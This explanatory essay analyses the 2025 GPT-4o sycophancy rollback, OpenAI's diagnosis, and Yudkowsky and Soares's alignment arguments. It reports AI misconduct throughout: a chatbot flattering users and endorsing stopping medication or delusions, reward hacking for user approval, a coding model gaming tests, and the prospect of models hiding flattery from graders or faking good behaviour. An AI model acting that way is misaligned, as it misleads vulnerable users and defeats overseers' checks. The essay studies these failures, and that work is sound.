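# Eliezer Yudkowsky on the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback as a small-scale alignment failure

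## What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it in May 2024 and made it the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users by April 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and endorse almost anything they told it, including things that were false or dangerous. By Monday 28 April, the company was withdrawing the update. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

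People still argue about the episode because it bears on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, reportedly saw it as a small-scale version of that problem. Whether he is right depends a good deal on how OpenAI trained the model, what it changed in April and what it checked before release.

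### How feedback shapes a chatbot

Developers first train a model like GPT-4o on a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but has no settled way of answering questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a particular behaviour. OpenAI described its own version in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes responses to prompts, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely.

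The rating is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the Model Spec (the company's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The choice of signals and the weight given to each determine how the assistant behaves.

Some of these signals come from people's judgements, and training on them is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can't grade every answer a model writes in training, so developers usually collect a limited set of human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. A common method (Bradley–Terry) gives answers A and B scores r_A and r_B, and tunes the scores so that the probability of a person preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give a probability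 of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The reward model then scores answers in place of people during training.

A reward learned from people's choices is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. People's choices are usually close to what is good for them, but not always. It also matters who is choosing. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) points out that standard RLHF uses expert annotators who follow written guidelines. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up has no guidelines and may simply have enjoyed the answer.

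### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's release notes mentioned better use of saved memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users were already complaining on the Friday. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) records that an X user called the model "very yes-man like lately" that day, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said he would fix it.

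Over the next few days, users posted many screenshots on X and Reddit. An account that comments on AI safety posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and had left their family for making radio signals come through the walls. GPT-4o replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully" (VentureBeat, 2025). Another user, Josh Whiton, asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English and received an estimate of 130 to 145. A third pitched a joke business selling literal "shit on a stick", which GPT-4o called genius and "performance art disguised as a gag gift" (Willison, 2025).

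All three were tests or jokes, and people post the most striking answers they get. The screenshots show how sycophantic the model could be, but not how often it gave such answers. At least one user presented a case as real. Gerken, in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, reported that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had praised their decision to come off medication. OpenAI declined to comment on the case.

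On Sunday 27 April, Altman conceded in a public post that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he said parts of it were very good (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). The plural "updates" includes the 27 March update as well as the one just released.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before the user's first message. A developer can rewrite these in minutes, far faster than retraining the model. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies from before and after the change. The old prompt included an instruction to try to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had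 launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had found an antidote, which seemed to blame the problem on one careless sentence. Willison added in an update that OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap.

The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman announced that it was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. OpenAI published a short explanation the same day and a much longer one on 2 May.

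### OpenAI's diagnosis

The short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave essentially one cause. OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, so the model drifted towards supportive but insincere answers. Joanne Jang, who headed the company's Model Behavior team, told Reddit users much the same, saying that the team had given too much weight to signals such as thumbs-up. A second VentureBeat (2025) article summarised her question-and-answer session.

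In the second post, OpenAI gave a more complicated account, which it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of those changes added a reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal consisted of or how much weight either signal carried. The company had also seen memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations,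 make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

It is not entirely clear how new the use of user approval in training was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs data for the first time, having collected it for years. But OpenAI's first post had mentioned thumbs feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. A February 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by To Vima, cited people involved in the training who said that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. If that practice predates April 2025, user approval already influenced training and the update increased its influence.

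An invented example shows why the dose matters. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval; the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Approval has weight w in the total reward and the primary signal has weight 1 − w. The totals are then:

- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

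The flattering answer scores higher when 0.6w exceeds 0.2, or when w is above one third. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still leads, 0.71 to 0.69. At 0.4, the flattering answer leads, 0.72 to 0.68, so training now pushes the model toward flattery. This happens even though nobody has told the model to flatter and the primary signal still favors the honest answer by the same margin.

The same invented numbers illustrate OpenAI's remark that changes which looked fine separately went wrong together. If the weight on approval rises from 0.15 to 0.25, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. If the weight stays at 0.15 but some other change makes the primary signal slightly worse at spotting flattery, so that the flattering answer scores 0.7 on it, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.755 to 0.73. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.725, a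 problem that a team testing each change separately would have missed.

OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether its case looked like this, but Han and colleagues reported a comparable experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict when a user would give an answer a heart emoji, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but a different weight for that prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version collected 9.7% more hearts than the baseline (p = 0.034, only modest evidence of a real effect) and the 0.3 version collected 28% more. Their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

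Some of the gain came from reward hacking, meaning the model learned a trick that raised its score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the most heavily trained version began saying goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who had not finished. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Meta's models became bubbly rather than dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about how severe the effect was at OpenAI. It does show that a modest weight on user approval changed a production chatbot in ways its developers had not asked for.

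### Why the review missed it

OpenAI puts each candidate model through several checks before launch, and the April update got through all of them. Its results on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, including on those for behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. They largely didn't cover whether the model was too agreeable to well-meaning users.

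OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares how they respond. The small group that received the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. The model had been trained partly to win approval, so a good result on a test of approval added little independent evidence. Meta's figures support this. Across ten versions of its chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The scores therefore predict hearts very well, but a live count of hearts will tend to confirm whatever the reward model already scores highly. Han and colleagues warned against using the score without separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

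The only pre-launch check that picked up a possible problem was the least formal one, in which experienced staff spend time talking to the model. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". Some of the staff reported that the model felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing, and some of the testers were more worried about tone and style. The company had no deployment test that measured sycophancy. It was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of the launch process.

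The Model Spec already stated that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", in the passage Nolan quoted. The update had good scores and happy test users, with only a few people's impressions against it, and OpenAI launched it. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised, among other reforms, to let behavioural problems block a release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted three months afterwards that OpenAI had still not disclosed which internal benchmarks it uses to decide when a model is ready, and listed who had authorised the update among the open questions.

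### What employees told the New York Times

In November 2025 the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It confirmed the outline of the company's account and added to it on three points.

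OpenAI had written that test users liked the new model. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful for A/B testing, where the version staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI's post includes "usage patterns" in its general description of A/B tests, but does not mention daily return as a reason for choosing this version.

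The internal objection also looks stronger in the newspaper's account. A member of the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees described a Slack channel the team had set up to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing. Perhaps the company meant only that the word was not on the testers' list of things to look for. By the employees' account, though, the team had identified the fault before launch, and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics than to the team's judgment.

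After the rollback, OpenAI told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version was the update of 27 March, known internally as GG, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The evidence that GG was sycophantic goes beyond anonymous sources. Altman's own post had blamed the last couple of updates, and the Wall Street Journal also described the restored model as still sycophantic. In March, weeks before HH went out, Altman and other company leaders had begun receiving odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

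The rollback removed the most extreme version and left a milder one as the default for hundreds of millions of people. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers who missed it. In January 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

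## What Yudkowsky said and how the argument works

Yudkowsky is credited with posts on X in April and May 2025 that treated the GPT-4o update as a small-scale example of the alignment problem, in which a system trained on approval learned to please people instead of telling them the truth. The wording and dates of those posts are unconfirmed. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletters reproduce many X posts, covered the episode in *AI #114* in the week of the rollback, and again in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* after OpenAI's second explanation. Neither piece quotes Yudkowsky on GPT-4o, but the posts may still exist, since Mowshowitz also wrote about the episode elsewhere.

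Other people read the episode this way at the time. Mowshowitz wrote that the dangers people had warned about were appearing early, in "relatively harmless and remarkably easy to spot form". Yudkowsky may have posted something similar, but his signed writing is a better guide to his reasoning. It contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is that approval was the wrong thing to reward. The other is that a model can end up pursuing something different from what its developers reward.

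### Approval as the wrong target

The posts credited to Yudkowsky make the argument about approval, which is a claim of specification failure. In a specification failure, the training signal rewards the wrong thing and the model learns it.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described this worry in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, in an essay called *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. Cotra imagined an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints, who want what is good for the child. Some are sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The rest are schemers, who have their own plans and behave well until they get the job. The child can judge applicants only by the impression they make, and all three kinds may make a good one.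 A developer who trains a powerful model by rewarding behaviour that looks good is in much the same position as the child.

Yudkowsky made a related point in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 20, he argued that human raters make systematic, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns perfectly from their feedback also learns the mistakes. He argued that a powerful enough system that maximised the rewards people gave it would be fatal.

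More data doesn't correct these mistakes, because they are systematic rather than random. In an invented example, an honest answer deserves 7 out of 10 and a flattering answer deserves 6, but raters add an average of 2 points for flattery. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 3. In the long run, the flattering answer averages 8 and the honest one 7. If ten people rate each answer, the honest one comes out ahead by luck about 23% of the time. If a thousand people rate each, it almost never does. With a hundred times as much feedback, the developer is much surer of the wrong ranking. A thumbs-up button used by hundreds of millions of people has this problem if the people pressing it share a taste for flattery.

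OpenAI's account of what happened in April fits the argument well, and people with no particular attachment to Yudkowsky's views also saw an alignment failure. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, blamed the behaviour on lapses in quality control while OpenAI was aligning the model. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *AI #114*, warned that without further advances in alignment, developers risk optimising for what is easy to measure, such as user engagement, at the expense of what they care about.

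So far, the argument gives developers a reason to find better measurements, but not much reason to fear extinction. The case for fearing extinction also depends on the premise that developers won't manage to remove such faults from their training signals, or that the faults will do more damage as models become more capable.

In the *Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz gave one reason to believe the premise. He was writing mainly about cheating, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been writing code that passed tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. He argued that a more capable model finds more ways to cheat, and that developers train it on more tasks, which are also harder to make cheat-proof. He concluded that the probability that training rewards cheating somewhere approaches one.

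If each of n tasks independently has a probability p of rewarding a trick the model can find, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, this is 63% for a thousand tasks and above 99.9% for ten thousand. A cleverer model also raises p. But the formula gives only the chance that a faulty task exists. Mowshowitz's argument also requires that task to teach the model a general habit, and one faulty task in ten thousand might teach it only a narrow trick, or very little. He thinks it can teach a general habit, which takes him partway towards Yudkowsky's other argument.

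### The argument in the book's supplement

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made that other argument in August 2025 in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an essay in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The essay discusses the April update but is mainly about people who became delusional while talking to chatbots.

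The press had reported many such cases by then. A mechanic who started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation was told by it that he had brought it to life and was fighting in a war between darkness and light. A woman who had kept her schizophrenia stable went into crisis after ChatGPT convinced her that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop her medication. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that small harms today foretell larger ones tomorrow, and they grant that chatbots also do a lot of good. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

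1. Asked in the abstract, ChatGPT gives the right answers. It agrees that a chatbot shouldn't push people towards psychosis, and it can describe how to avoid doing so.
2. In a conversation that is drifting into grandiosity, it does the opposite. It tells users that they are brilliant and on to something important, and it escalates as they get worse.
3. Developers tried to stop this. OpenAI rewrote the system prompt within days and promised changes to its training and guardrails.
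4. The behaviour continued. Yudkowsky and Soares cite an essay by Kaj Sotala showing that it was still easy to produce in July 2025, and they describe ChatGPT as obsequious as late as 19 August.
5. The model's drives are therefore only loosely connected to what its developers intended.

One objection is that some of these people would have become psychotic anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares put ChatGPT's audience at nearly 200 million people a day and say that about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives. On those figures, about 6 million daily users would have an episode even without chatbots. Spread evenly over sixty years, that is 100,000 a year, so a few hundred anecdotes can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

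They reply with a comparison to an imaginary man called John. John agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad, and that telling a pre-psychotic friend that they are a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe would inflame it. He then tells his pre-psychotic friends exactly that. On this view, nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if his friends would have broken down anyway or he is helpful to most people he meets.

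The comparison answers the objection because it moves the question from what happened to the users to how the chatbot behaved. (Yudkowsky and Soares also think that chatbots caused some of the cases, since many of the people had no history of mental illness, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) The comparison is less convincing about the chatbot's motives. If John knows what he is doing, his conduct shows that he doesn't care enough about his friends. But a model that answers an abstract question correctly may fail to recognise the same situation two hundred messages into a conversation about a new theory of physics. That would be a serious fault, but one that better recognition might fix.

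One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples has two possible explanations. Allan Brooks, whose case the New York Times investigated, got out of a delusion partly by describing it to a second chatbot, which quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. When the reporters tested whether the second chatbot could fall into the same behaviour, it did. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as further evidence that knowing better doesn't determine what a model does. But one would also expect this result if a long conversation makes the problem harder for a model to detect.

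The steps about persistence have a different weakness. Many of the press reports came out well after 28 April, but the conversations they describe may have taken place earlier. Mowshowitz said in early May that such delusions had been going on for a while and that the update had made them much worse. Sotala's examples are better evidence because they show what models were still doing in July. Even so, persistence through the summer isn't surprising, because OpenAI had rolled back to a version that its own employees considered sycophantic.

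Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that "you don't get what you train for". They describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. Engineers don't write a model's values into it line by line, and many different internal arrangements could produce the same scores in training. They argue that training often produces a brittle proxy for the goal, which works in familiar conditions but diverges from the goal in others. The model's abilities needn't be brittle in the same way, so it could be commercially useful for years while the connection between its drives and its makers' wishes stayed weak, until greater capability broke that connection.

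They limit their claims about the drives themselves. ChatGPT doesn't appear to be planning to cause as much psychosis as possible. When a hedge fund manager falls under its influence, it doesn't try to get the manager to pay vulnerable people to chat with it. They describe local behaviours that push in a bad direction, not a mature and consistent goal. These behaviours are far from those of an AI that pursues its own ends strategically, and the book has to supply the rest of the case for that.

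They also concede that there is "a decent chance" companies will largely fix the symptom. But they think a patch would hide the oddity without removing its source. They expect more oddities to follow, at least until models become clever enough to fake the behaviour engineers are looking for, much as Cotra's schemers do.

The concession makes the argument harder to test with sycophancy scores, because Yudkowsky and Soares have already said that the underlying problem would remain if the scores fell. Their expectation that other strange behaviour will keep appearing is more useful for testing it, because that expectation could turn out to be wrong.

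They add that the failures are too weird for anyone to hope that models will acquire humanlike values on their own. Flattery is an awkward example of this because people flatter one another all the time, and a model that learns from human writing and human approval has many chances to pick up the habit. It looks less human to keep flattering someone who is breaking down when there is nothing obvious to gain.

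### Telling the two arguments apart

Yudkowsky and Soares are describing goal misgeneralisation, in which the model acquires drives that differ from what the training signal rewarded. Yudkowsky had already made this argument in 2022, in item 16 of the *List of Lethalities*. He wrote that training a system on an exact signal doesn't give it the goal of pursuing that signal. His example was natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people don't set out to maximise the number of their descendants, and many use contraception.

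Let V be what is good for the user, R the reward in training and G whatever the trained model pursues. In specification failure, R differs from V, so a model whose G matches R still pursues the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, G differs from R, although the two may have agreed on everything the model met in training. Both can happen at once. Either way, the model behaves in ways its developers didn't want, so bad behaviour alone doesn't show which has occurred.

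Suppose training rewarded only the user's approval, and one model learned to seek approval while another learned a fixed habit of praise. Three hypothetical situations show when the two models differ.

| Situation | What earns the user's approval | Model that seeks approval | Model with a habit of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user shares a weak poem and hopes to hear that it is good | Praise | Praises | Praises |
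| A user asks for harsh criticism and marks praise down | Criticism | Criticises | Praises |
| A user believes they have discovered the secret of the universe | Agreement | Agrees | Agrees |

The two models behave differently only with the user who wants criticism. The people in the psychosis cases resemble the believer in the bottom row, who is delighted with the chatbot and would probably press thumbs-up. A model that had learned exactly what users reward would encourage that person too, so the stories that Yudkowsky and Soares collected are compatible with their argument but aren't evidence for it over specification failure.

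OpenAI's actual reward also included signals for correctness and safety. If the total reward would have penalised encouraging a delusion and GPT-4o encouraged one anyway, that would be a sign of misgeneralisation. If approval outweighed the other signals in such conversations, GPT-4o learned what OpenAI rewarded. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted the signals, which would settle this.

Another test is to change the signal and see whether the behaviour stops. The steps about failed fixes are meant to be such a test, but they work only if the faulty signal has been removed. Mowshowitz complained in the *Post Mortem* that OpenAI's explanation contained no promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. If approval was still part of the reward, continued flattery is what we would expect from a specification failure.

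Surprise isn't a good test either. An X user quoted in *AI #114* claimed, without a source, that a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users were quicker to press thumbs-down. Nobody at OpenAI would have wanted that, but if the claim is true, the model learned the signal faithfully, because avoiding Croatian did avoid thumbs-downs.

That week, Jerry Tworek, a researcher at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz disagreed about how faithfully models learn their training signals. Tworek wrote that every current training method makes models "extremely obedient to what they're trained to do". He thought developers should therefore keep improving the objective, and that releasing models while the stakes are low is a good way to learn. Mowshowitz replied that the claim about obedience didn't seem accurate, and that even if it were true now, there were many reasons to doubt it would hold in a much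 larger training run.

The April update by itself fits Tworek's view rather well. OpenAI gave more weight to approval, and GPT-4o became better at getting it. Someone who shares that view can be alarmed that OpenAI set the target carelessly and still think the remedy is a better target. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a better target wouldn't be enough. To support that, they need evidence of a model departing from its training signal, not only from its developers' hopes.

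The two arguments can also work together. Mowshowitz suggested that once training has rewarded sycophancy enough, a model may develop "a generalized drive" towards such behaviour, which could then be extremely hard to remove. The faulty reward would thus create a drive that outlasts it. The range of GPT-4o's behaviour may be a sign of such a drive, since OpenAI wrote that the updated model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". But angry people often like to hear that they are right, so ordinary approval-seeking could also explain that behaviour.

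If Mowshowitz is right, correcting the reward partway through training won't undo the damage. He thought developers who find a model exploiting a fault in its training probably have to go back to a copy saved before it learned to do so, however expensive that is. To test this, developers could take a model that had learned to flatter, remove user approval from its reward, penalise flattery in a wide range of conversations, and then try it in conversations unlike those. If it still flattered users, specification failure would be a poor explanation and Yudkowsky and Soares would have a much stronger case.

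## Other explanations of the same failure

Most people who wrote about the update in spring 2025 wanted to know why OpenAI had released such a strange product, and few used a theory of superintelligence to explain it. They blamed the company's testing, the thumbs-up button, the pressure to grow, or the difficulty of tuning a chatbot's personality. These explanations overlap, and several people held more than one. Each suggests a remedy, but Yudkowsky's argument gives reasons to doubt that any of these remedies would be enough.

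### Missing tests and a bad decision

OpenAI concluded that it had tested for the wrong things and then made the wrong launch decision. Before April, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and a poor result could not block a launch by itself. OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process, write more tests of whether models follow the Model Spec, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

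There is a good case that testing for sycophancy and listening to testers would have been enough to prevent the failure. A sycophancy test was clearly feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had built one in 2022 and OpenAI was developing its own. Staff who tried the model by hand had also noticed something wrong, and if OpenAI had listened to them, it would never have released this version of GPT-4o to the public. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over those testers.

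Mowshowitz was harsher about the procedure. He was stunned that bad behaviour had not been grounds for blocking a launch, and he would have given the hands-on testers a veto. He also wanted tests for every rule in the Model Spec and every failure OpenAI could think of. But he agreed with John David Pressman, who writes about language models, that such basic mistakes were good news. If OpenAI had taken every sensible precaution and still released this model, the problem would look very hard. Since it had skipped some obvious precautions, taking them should help a lot. AI companies also have a commercial reason to take them, because these faults make their products less useful. Mowshowitz wasn't confident that the companies would learn the lesson, and he didn't expect such tests to work on a superintelligence.

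Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, was less sure that testing was the main problem. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy but that this was "only part of the story", and he wondered what the tests would have shown. He had given one reason for doubt a week earlier in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), where he said that a developer who tells a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

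An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose flattery raises a model's approval score by 0.3 points, but graders subtract 1 point whenever they spot it. If they spot it with probability d, flattery changes the expected score by 0.3 − d. Training then discourages flattery that graders catch more than 30% of the time and still encourages the rest. The model stops telling people who can't spell that they have an IQ of 140, but remains slightly too kind about their business plans. If the launch test relies on the same graders, the model will probably do well on it.

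Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the testing explanation in much the same way, predicting a game of whack-a-mole with the symptoms. A test can show that a model flatters people without showing why it does, or whether retraining has removed the tendency or only its most recognisable forms.

That reply is stronger against training as a remedy than against blocking launches. A company that refuses to release a sycophantic model protects its users whatever caused the sycophancy. Blocking a launch fails only if nobody notices the fault beforehand, or if the model hides it. In April 2025 people noticed the fault before launch and the model didn't hide it, so a veto would have worked.

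### Reward that comes from users

Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours in November 2023 after its board fired Altman, called GPT-4o's sycophancy "the inevitable result of shaping LLM personalities using A/B tests and controls". In the same posts, which VentureBeat quoted during the rollback, he said the same thing was happening to Microsoft's Copilot.

Shear gave a fuller account after OpenAI's second post. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers can go wrong if the model copies their surface features but ignores their intended effect. Reinforcement learning can go wrong if the model finds a shortcut to the reward. He thought developers need both methods, but that no single balance between them suits every situation. The harm from a shortcut depends on where the reward comes from. A model rewarded for solving mathematics problems may earn the reward without sound reasoning,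 which Shear considered no great problem. But if the reward comes from users, he wrote, the model "will TRY TO HACK OUR MINDS". He wanted developers to stop using rewards from users altogether.

Ryan Lowe, another former OpenAI employee, was glad that the company had explained itself, but he called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all because he didn't think anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

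One explanation concerns the form of the data. Nathan Lambert, an RLHF researcher, inferred that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lambert (2025) noted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that such a model learns from single answers, whereas a textbook reward model learns from pairs. In the simplest version, an answer with score r gets a thumbs-up with probability 1/(1 + e^−r), which doesn't depend on any other answer. A user who approves of a flattering answer hasn't seen the honest one, which they might have preferred. The data also come only from users who choose to rate answers. Lambert could see why someone would press thumbs-down in frustration, but he had long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up.

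If this is the problem, developers can try to collect better judgements. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Lambert quoted, suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A stranger judging an answer that praises someone else's poem has less reason to enjoy the praise. OpenAI proposed in its first post to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Bad advice about a marriage might please someone tonight and look terrible in six months, so asking later would catch some mistakes that an immediate rating misses. It would still miss others, because a person who remains deluded after six months may also be very satisfied.

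Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this explanation, which is close to his own argument about specification failure. He also has views about what the better target would be. Some months after the rollback, Tim Hua tested how readily various models validated a simulated user's delusions, and graded them partly on whether they followed therapeutic practices such as gentle questioning without direct confrontation. In a response quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI Craziness Notes*, Yudkowsky praised the work but objected to training a model to handle people in this way. He said he would aim for an AI that would "just outright blurt out when it thought the human was wrong".

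Yudkowsky and Shear disagree about how much a better training target would help. Shear worries far less about a model that cheats at mathematics than about one that manipulates people. Yudkowsky thinks a model trained entirely on mathematics could also acquire drives that nobody chose, which would become dangerous if the model became capable enough. Removing user feedback from the reward would remove one bad influence on those drives, but it would not give developers control over them.

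Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher quoted in the same newsletter, also saw danger in optimising for human approval, but she described a different kind of disaster. She had argued ten years earlier that an AI built this way might produce a "hyper-efficient memetic virus", an idea that is extremely good at spreading. She thought such an AI seemed less dangerous than some other designs, because pursuing approval gave it no incentive to take over the world. She said that what people were seeing in 2025 wasn't literally her scenario but made it a bit less far-fetched.

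### Usage and money

Goedecke's *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* calls sycophancy a dark pattern, a term for designs that serve a company by getting users to act against their own interests. On this explanation, people come back to a chatbot that flatters them, OpenAI chose the April version partly because they came back, and nothing malfunctioned.

The company's interest in usage was fairly new. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired a firm to measure how many people used the product each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By 2025 OpenAI's stated aim was "healthy engagement", and a spokeswoman said that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is no doubt true of many people, but OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people for a month and found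 that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Perhaps unhappy people use ChatGPT more, rather than heavy use making them unhappy, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that it is doing someone good.

Events after the rollback strengthen the commercial explanation. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI restored the old model within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some needed time to move their work, and others missed GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI later said that their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users.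 An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ordinary ChatGPT menu on 13 February 2026. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could keep using it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are chatbots they configure themselves. Software developers can still use two 2024 versions, both older than the sycophantic updates, and OpenAI plans to shut those versions down on 14 January 2027. Only paying customers had regained access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the 0.1% daily usage that OpenAI reported in January understates its popularity among people who could choose it.

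Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI had been trying to increase engagement. He pointed out that long conversations cost the company money, and said people who trained models' behaviour at the leading labs had told him that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". He wrote this in early May, six months before employees told the New York Times about the return rate. Both accounts may be right, because the product team could have selected for flattery even if the trainers never thought about retention.

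Suppose OpenAI has five candidate models and releases the one with the highest return rate. The best of five is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above average on return rate, if return rate is normally distributed. If flattery is also normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.5 with return rate, half of that advantage carries over, so the released model will be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI could select a more flattering model this way without anyone wanting one.

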